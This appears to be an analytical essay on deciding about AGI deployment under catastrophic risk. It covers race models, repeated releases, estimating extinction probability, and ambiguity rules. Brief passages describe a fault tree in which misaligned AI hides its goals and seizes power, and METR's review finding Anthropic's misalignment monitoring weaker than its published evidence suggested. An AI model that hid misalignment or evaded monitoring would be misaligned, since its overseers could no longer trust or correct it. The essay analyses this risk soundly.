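So far one society has made the decision. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, considers two players who are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The system works safely with probability π and is then worth V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The leader also pays a cost I, and the follower receives a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

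leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because the catastrophe harms the follower as much as the leader. The term cancels out when a player compares leading with following, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to go first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system is 90% likely to be safe. A catastrophe would lower each player's payoff by 100, and deployment lowers the leader's by 1. If the system is safe, the leader gets a prize worth 5 and the follower gets nothing. The leader's expected payoff is then 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5. That is a bad gamble, but the follower's expected payoff is −10, so each player would rather lead. If a catastrophe would instead lower each payoff by 1,000, the leader's expected payoff is −96.5 and the follower's is −100, so leading is still better by 3.5.

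Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, a player prefers leading to following once the prize is above about 1.1, although deployment has a positive expected value only above about 12.2. A worse catastrophe widens the region. Raising the loss from catastrophe to 1,000 moves the upper threshold to about 112 and leaves the lower one unchanged. Tan doubts that even a smaller disaster would stop the race, because the winner would still take the whole prize.

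A player who believes its own system is safer has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, going first halves the expected loss from catastrophe, from 20 to 10. That reduction is enough to make it deploy a system with no commercial value.

This result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of catastrophe. If the rival would hold back too, the alternative to −6.5 is 0 for the time being, and the catastrophe no longer cancels out. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. He also cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can settle on restraint before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds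 the advantage of being first. Tan's model lets the probability of safety rise with research time, but he does not calculate the value of the option to wait, which he leaves to future work.

Rivalry therefore removes the value of waiting when a player who waits only lets someone less patient decide. The formula still works, but "abstain" is no longer worth 0, and each player's best choice leads to a result neither wants. Tan's remedies change the payoffs by making the leader liable for the damage or by sharing the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would need about 48% of the prize to close the region completely.

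### Thirty-five releases at 2%

AI companies release new models every few months, so a risk that looks tolerable for one release may be taken dozens of times. Häggström warns against applying an acceptable level of risk to each release separately. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen such releases, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive.

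If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the probability of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each one would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

The independence assumption is doubtful, however. Suppose people think it equally likely that every release of this kind of AI carries a 4% risk and that none carries any. The first release still has a 2% risk, but the chance of surviving 35 releases is now 62%, and each release people survive is some evidence that the releases carry no risk. The risk per release could instead rise if later models are much more capable than earlier ones, and a safe record with weak systems would then be little evidence about strong ones. Häggström's warning holds either way, because limiting the risk of a single release doesn't limit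 the total risk of the series.

### Ruin and averages

Nassim Taleb and his co-authors argue that anyone who keeps taking a risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, however small the risk is each time, and will then have no chance to recover. They conclude that averages are misleading when ruin is possible.

Repeatedly taking a bet with positive expected value can make ruin almost certain. For example, a gambler might stake everything on each round of a game with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. Each round raises the expected amount by 20%. If 1,000 people start with $1 each and play ten rounds, about six of them will have $1,024 and the others will have nothing. The average across the group is about $6.19, so the game looks profitable, but each player is 99.4% likely to go broke.

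Humanity is in the position of a single player, so this is a serious objection to anyone who works out the value of one round and multiplies. A defender of expected utility can reply that the analyst can instead list whole histories, such as "ten wins" or "ruin in round three", and give each one a utility that includes everything ruin rules out later. In the betting game, the choice is then between $1 for certain and a 0.6% chance of $1,024. Anyone who values $1,024 less than 165 times as highly as $1 will refuse to play all ten rounds, which expected utility theory permits.

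The same approach works for AI releases. Suppose each safe release adds 3 units of benefit, each release has an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe wipes out all earlier gains and leaves the world at −100. The first release has an expected value of 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 100 = +0.94. Someone who looked only at this figure might approve every later release too.

| Number of releases planned | Chance of surviving them all | Benefit if all are safe | Expected value of the plan |
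|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 3 | +0.9 |
| 16 | 72% | 48 | +7.1 |
| 35 | 49% | 105 | +1.1 |
| 50 | 36% | 150 | −9.0 |

The best plan is to stop after 16 releases. By then the world has gained 48 units on top of its original 100, and a 2% chance of losing all 148 outweighs a 98% chance of gaining another 3. A long enough series has negative expected value, even though the first release was worth making. The calculation therefore treats ruin as permanent, and the risk it justifies falls as people have more to lose.

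The reply shows that expected utility can represent ruin, but it doesn't establish how bad ruin is. A person who set the loss at 10 instead of 100 would get a much longer series. A person whose utility was proportional to money would play all ten rounds of the betting game and almost certainly end up with nothing. Taleb and his co-authors are right to criticize careless averaging over rounds, but repetition alone does not make the loss infinite.

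### What a six-week delay buys

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the announcement. The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said it was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it.

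The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days from the group's model, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

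How much time the delay gained depends on the danger. If the main worry is that someone steals this particular model, or that Anthropic trains it badly, the delay gave six weeks for work before training starts. If the worry is that some company will reach a dangerous level of capability before anyone knows how to control it, the delay gave the whole field only two to three days.

The difference is large even under generous assumptions. Suppose safety research halves the probability of catastrophe every year, starting from 10%. Six extra weeks would lower it to about 9.2%, a gain of roughly 0.9 units in the example of the technology worth +20 or −100. Two and a half extra days would lower it to about 9.95%, a gain of less than 0.1 units. Both figures leave out the benefits lost to the delay, but that loss would also be small if useful capabilities arrived only a few days late.

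Other kinds of delay gain more time. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which he describes as a speed limit. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A rule that applied to every company would also reduce the problem in Tan's model, because no domestic rival could use the time to get ahead.

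Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. A slowdown that long would probably require an agreement with China, because American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei.

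## Whether the probability of AI catastrophe can be estimated

Every calculation so far has taken the probability of catastrophe as given. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science said on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support the number. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also gives at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes a verbal estimate from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

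Critics who call the probability of AI catastrophe unquantifiable may mean that there are no past cases to count, that there is no accepted theory to calculate from, or that no forecaster has shown skill at such questions. Better evidence might fill these gaps. But some critics mean that no number would be meaningful here, however much anyone learned.

### Knight, Keynes and betting odds

The view that some probabilities have no number goes back to two books published in 1921. In one, *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as a regular cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group of similar cases. The manufacturer will still form an opinion and act on it, but Knight thought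 that opinion was different in kind from a measured frequency.

John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. He thought this relation often had no numerical value, and that some probabilities could not even be ranked against each other. In 1937 he wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

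The philosopher Frank Ramsey replied in 1926 that he could not perceive Keynes's logical relations. He proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by what the person would do, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea independently. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event happens. If you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for $10, your probability for the event is 10%. The method doesn't require a record of similar events, so it works for a war or an election as well as for a dice game.

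Someone might sell two tickets, one that pays $100 if there is an AI catastrophe by 2050 and one that pays $100 if there isn't. If they charge $10 for the first and $80 for the second, a buyer can take both for $90 and collect $100 whatever happens. To avoid such a certain loss, the two prices have to add up to $100, and a person's prices in general have to obey the laws of probability. Savage's proof doesn't need the assumption, made here, that every extra dollar matters equally.

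An ordinary bet on human extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be left to collect. The usual solution is to reverse the payments. A sceptic gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. Without interest, a pessimist who sees a 10% chance of extinction in that time would break even by repaying about $111. At 5% interest, the break-even repayment rises to about $181. Someone with no fear of extinction would accept the same terms if they were willing to borrow at 6.1%, so the bet reveals very little about how likely the pessimist thinks extinction is.

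Even a perfect measurement of someone's probability of AI catastrophe would show only what that person believes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of AI doom from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Yampolskiy. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage explain well why a probability for a unique event can be meaningful, but their explanation gives a government no reason to prefer either estimate.

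### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology, largely accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but they object to a state restricting people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who wants to justify a policy must therefore be able to persuade a sceptic using past cases, reasoning from a theory, or a record of good judgement. They argue that all three methods fail for extinction by AI.

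An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident rate among similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, but a Greek exit from the eurozone could at least be compared with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from treaties. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

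An estimate based on past technologies depends heavily on which ones are counted. If something has not happened in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance of happening on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). An analyst who counts ten earlier technologies as momentous as AI, none of which caused a catastrophe, gets 1/12, or about 8%. One who counts a thousand inventions gets about 0.1%. Both use the same historical record, which doesn't determine which inventions to count.

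A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help estimate how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have tried to predict how much computation a human-level system will need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions much less reliable than the asteroid models. The predictions also don't address whether such a system could be controlled.

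An analyst could instead borrow the fault tree from nuclear engineering. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds superintelligent AI, that it has dangerous goals, that its makers don't notice, that it tries to seize power, and that nobody stops it. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance given the ones before, the probability of catastrophe is about 3%. If each has a 70% chance, the probability is 17%, and at 30% it is 0.24%. Modest disagreements about each step thus produce a seventyfold disagreement about the result. Rasmussen's team could look up how often valves stick, but there are no comparable records for these steps.

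### Track records

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, and people often trust a forecaster who has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record justifies this trust when the forecast is about AI. Success at forecasting elections, for example, is no evidence that someone can predict an alien landing, so we would not believe an election forecaster who announced one.

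They also show that a track record hardly reveals errors about rare events. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, that forecaster may overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet such rare events make up so little of either forecaster's work that their average scores are almost the same. To be 95% sure of ranking the two correctly, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

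The logarithmic rule may even encourage forecasters to exaggerate small risks. A forecaster receives an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to an event that happens, but only a tiny one for giving 1% to an event that never does. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect other upward biases, since people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting.

This argument is strong against anyone who claims to distinguish 1% from one in a million, but weaker against an estimate of 10%, because forecasters can test their 10% estimates on ordinary questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 ordinary events a 10% chance, about 30 should happen, and if only three do, the estimates were clearly too high. The main difficulty is that AI catastrophe has no comparison cases, so it is unclear whether accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to it.

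### What is lost without numbers

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer language. If someone calls a risk "negligible", readers may take the word to mean one in a hundred or one in a million, so the forecast is harder to correct than one stated as a number.

Stating probabilities also helps people find out where they disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day within five years, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 5% if it happened. The colleague sees an 80% chance of such an attack, and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. If five years pass without an attack, the colleague must lower it to 9.2%. Neither can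 prove the other wrong about the risk of catastrophe, but both have said in advance what would change their minds. The method works only if people can agree on which events to treat as signs, and much of the disagreement about AI seems to come from broader differences of outlook.

Another reply is that unreliable estimates do not justify inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. But if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would raise it. Given the same uncertainty, governments should also ask which policies would still be adequate if the risk were high.

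Narayanan and Kapoor answer that only people who want to restrict others must justify their estimates. This is a principle about the use of state power, and it is reasonable for most technologies. It is less convincing when the activity might kill people who never agreed to it, because those people could equally demand a justification from the developers.

The risk is also hard to estimate because, as Amodei points out, it depends on how people build and govern AI. Companies try to make AI controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no natural baseline without precautions. A cost-benefit analyst therefore needs a separate probability for each option, such as building now or building after two more years of safety research, and can't get these from a single estimate of "the risk from AI".

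### Surveys and tournaments

The best-known survey of AI researchers took place in 2023, before most of the systems now in use existed. Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

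Such a survey is good evidence of what researchers thought, though, as with any survey, those who replied may differ from those who didn't. It cannot show that they were right, because being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting their effect on civilisation. The result also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most.

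The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used a more thorough method. It brought together 80 experts on various hazards and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term geopolitical questions. They exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert's final estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

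The tournament's organisers could not reward forecasters for being right about extinction, so they rewarded them partly for predicting one another's forecasts. This can work if thinking carefully about the question is the best way to predict what others will conclude. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters in a future tournament could start from the first one's published medians. Their forecasts would then converge even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

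In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the questions, neither group was clearly more accurate, and people with better short-term records did not have noticeably higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. These results weaken a common reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower figure. They don't show that the experts' figure is better, because someone can correctly predict AI's progress in mathematics and still be wrong about whether people will control it.

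In November 2026 Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers had given. This agreement probably reflects shared training text rather than independent judgment. The models were trained on overlapping collections of text that may include the surveys themselves, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Answers tended to rise with a model's price, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to about 13% for a typical expensive one. Kauk treats this as an association that might or might not reflect better understanding.

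*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the same month on another survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Nobody can infer a probability of catastrophe from this policy preference, because a researcher might favour a halt if catastrophe seems likely, or if it seems unlikely but unbearably bad.

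How much the disagreement matters depends on the size of the loss. The table applies the figures to the technology with a benefit of 20, for three possible loss sizes. The comparison is rough because the questions were not identical.

| Estimate | Loss of 100 (break-even 16.7%) | Loss of 1,000 (break-even 2%) | Loss of 10,000 (break-even 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 0.38% | Build | Build | Abstain |
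| Tournament AI experts' median, 3% | Build | Abstain | Abstain |
| AI researchers' median, 5% | Build | Abstain | Abstain |
| Language models' median, 10% | Build | Abstain | Abstain |
| AI researchers' mean, 16.2% | Build, barely | Abstain | Abstain |
| Harvard audience's mean, 50.5% | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

Experts' and superforecasters' median estimates differ about eightfold. The two groups would give the same advice if the loss were 100 or 10,000, but different advice if it were 1,000. Whether the probability can be estimated well enough therefore depends on the size of the loss. Individual estimates range from 0% to 70%, which includes the thresholds for all three losses, and averaging them helps only if there is some reason to think that their errors cancel out.

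### When the calculation is wrong

A detailed calculation would be more persuasive than a poll, but it can fail too. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, some physicists worried that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three project scientists summarised the calculations. They concluded that a self-propagating chain of reactions was unlikely to start, because the heated air would always lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

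In "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, for instance about how readily nitrogen nuclei react. Even then, they calculated that the reaction would lose more energy than it produced. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, which only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could have produced. They still wanted further work, because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

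They were right about the atmosphere, but eight years later physicists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, got a different fusion calculation badly wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the reactions of the lithium-7 in the fuel, which supplied a large part of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use this case to show that experts can understand a theory and still apply it through a faulty model.

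They draw a general lesson. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the probability a decision-maker needs is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, so you give it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, you still think catastrophe is unlikely and put the probability at one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe occurs is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

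The chance that an argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest judging an argument in parts, by asking whether its theory is adequate, whether the model fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. Even the calculations are a serious worry, since hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong despite knowing that a mistake can kill.

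### Two colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential safety analysis estimated the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation, based on cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions throughout the universe without apparently destroying stars. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong, which is far higher than the estimated risk.

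One assumption was indeed faulty. Five years after the collider started up, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to discuss them would be on a planet that had escaped them by luck. After correcting for this, they calculated an upper bound of one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't always mean the danger is greater, but nobody could have known that about this flaw until someone corrected it.

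Physicists addressed the worry that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create dangerous black holes with several arguments, each a backup for the one before. Any black hole the collider made should evaporate almost at once. If that theory is wrong, a stable black hole should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have lodged similar ones in the Earth without harm. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Because each argument covers part of the chance that the previous one fails, together they protect much better than a more precise version of a single argument would.

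The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider doesn't justify extreme confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure as an overall estimate. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They admit that nobody really knows that last probability.

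Their formula therefore still requires a guess about how likely the reasoning behind an estimate is to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since they argue that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. But the formula shows what a person must believe to defend a very low number. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.01%. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is mistaken, and the risk in that case would be 5%, the total risk is about 0.06%, six times the original figure.

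Correcting a higher estimate for the chance that its argument is unsound can raise or lower it. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 10% and has a 30% chance of being unsound, which seems fair for anything this speculative. If the risk would be 2% without the argument, the overall estimate falls to 7.6%. If it would be 40%, the estimate rises to 19%, which is above the break-even probability of 16.7%. Doubt about an argument for AI catastrophe therefore makes the estimate less certain without moving it in a known direction, whereas doubt about a collider's safety case will almost always raise the estimated risk.

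### METR's verdict on Anthropic

AI companies cannot wait for this dispute to be settled before they release a model, so in practice they judge the danger of particular systems over short periods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment risk through a chain of claims, somewhat like a fault tree with verbal ratings instead of numerical probabilities. Two of the claims are that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

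These words are imprecise enough that two readers could accept every claim and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of seven. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 30% to 45% chance of failure, the chance that hidden misalignment exists and the safeguards would not contain it is between 0.3% and about 2.3%.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were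 also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Unpublished examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so an outsider with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic.

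Because the verdict rests on limited capabilities, it provides little evidence about stronger models. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and was based on much greater access to Anthropic's data. It covered the danger that AI systems might take over AI research and speed it up. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

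## How to decide without a single probability

Anthropic and METR both rated the risk from one generation of models as low without giving a probability. A government deciding about much more capable systems may also be unable to justify one. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding in that situation, but the rules can lead to opposite choices about a technology like AI.

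### Ellsberg's urns

In Savage's theory, a coherent person acts on a single set of probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg posed the best-known challenge to this theory in 1961. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a simple version of his thought experiment. Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also contains 100 red and black balls, but you don't know how many of each. You pick an urn and a colour, and win $100 if a ball drawn at random from that urn has that colour. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A.

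If you prefer urn A both when betting on black and when betting on red, you seem to think that each color has less than a 50% chance in urn B. But the two chances in urn B have to add up to 100%, so no single probability of drawing black from it can explain both preferences.

Another of Ellsberg's urn examples shows which axiom people violate. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. The same people choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because they know that exactly 60 balls would win. Adding yellow improves both bets in the same way, so under the independence axiom it should not reverse their preference.

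Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, denied that this was a mistake. He thought many reasonable people would deliberately violate Savage's axioms in such cases. They act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, thinks this attitude makes more sense outside the laboratory. When two models of a situation have completely different implications, we probably don't understand the situation, and it may differ from both models, just as the urn might also contain green balls. But caution requires unusually little sacrifice with Ellsberg's urns, because both offer the same $100 prize, whereas a society that avoids the unknown odds of advanced AI has to give up some of its benefits.

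### A range instead of a number

An imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities used in place of a single number, can be enough for a decision. In the example of the technology worth +20 or −100, the expected value of deploying is 20 − 120p. If analysts can say only that p lies between 0.001 and 0.1, the expected value lies between +8 and +19.88. Deploying is better than abstaining at every probability in that range, so analysts don't need to know the exact one.

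Sunstein makes the same point about regulation in an article on Knightian uncertainty. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even if nobody can say which amounts in that range are more likely. He calls this situation bounded uncertainty, as opposed to pure uncertainty, where analysts cannot even give a range.

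Now suppose p lies between 0.001 and 0.2, a range that includes the break-even probability of 1/6. The expected value of deploying could be anything from −4 to +19.88.

The principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely can give opposite advice depending on how the analyst divides them up. If every value of p between 0.001 and 0.2 is equally likely, the average is about 0.1, and deploying is worth about +8. If instead the two outcomes, safe and catastrophic, are equally likely, p is 0.5 and deploying is worth −40. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary, and this example supports him.

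### Four rules for the wider range

Someone who follows maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option. Deploying could result in −100 and abstaining gives 0, so they abstain. They would do so whatever the range for p, even if p were one in a billion.

Maxmin expected utility is a less extreme rule. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected utility at every probability in the range and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If p ranges from 0.001 to 0.2, the lowest expected utility of deploying is −4, so the society abstains. If the top of the range is 0.1 instead, the lowest is +8, so the society deploys.

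Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its own axioms. They kept completeness, transitivity and continuity but weakened independence. If you mix two options with the same certain outcome, your preference between them must not change. If you mix them with an uncertain bet it may change, because uncertain bets can offset each other. Suppose you toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in urn B. Your chance of winning is now exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains, so you might prefer the coin toss to either bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences satisfy their axioms behave as though they had a set C of probability distributions and ranked each option f by:

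J(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

Like Savage's, their theorem is about coherence, so it doesn't determine which probabilities a government should include in the set. In the example, only the highest p matters, because the society deploys if it is below 1/6 and abstains if it is above. If a government included every published estimate of AI doom, up to Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the lowest expected value of deploying would be about −99.9, and the rule would be almost the same as maximin. People who disagreed about the probability would then disagree about which estimates to include.

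The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of best and worst. If w is the weight on the worst case, the value of deploying with the wider range is:

(1 − w) × 19.88 + w × (−4)

This is positive unless w is above about 83%, so only a very pessimistic society would abstain. But Hurwicz's rule can also use the outcomes themselves, +20 and −100, instead of the expected values, which gives 20 − 120w. The society then abstains if w is above 1/6. This is the original formula with w in place of p, so a government that cannot justify a probability would have to justify a degree of pessimism instead.

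Finally, the philosopher Isaac Levi defended a permissive rule, under which an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected utility for at least one probability in the range. Deploying has the highest expected utility if p is 0.001, and abstaining does if p is 0.2, so the society may do either.

| Rule | p from 0.001 to 0.1 | p from 0.001 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Abstain | Abstain |
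| Maxmin expected utility | Deploy (+8) | Abstain (−4) |
| Hurwicz, equal weights on the best and worst expected values | Deploy (+13.9) | Deploy (+7.9) |
| Permissive rule | Deploy | Either |

The rules disagree much less if the society can also wait for a perfect test, which reduces the benefit from 20 to 15. Waiting has an expected value of 15(1 − p), which is between 12 and almost 15 across the wider range. Someone using either maxmin expected utility or Hurwicz's rule with equal weights would wait. Waiting is better than never deploying at every probability in the range, so even the permissive rule excludes never deploying. It still permits deploying immediately, which is best if p is below about 4.8%.

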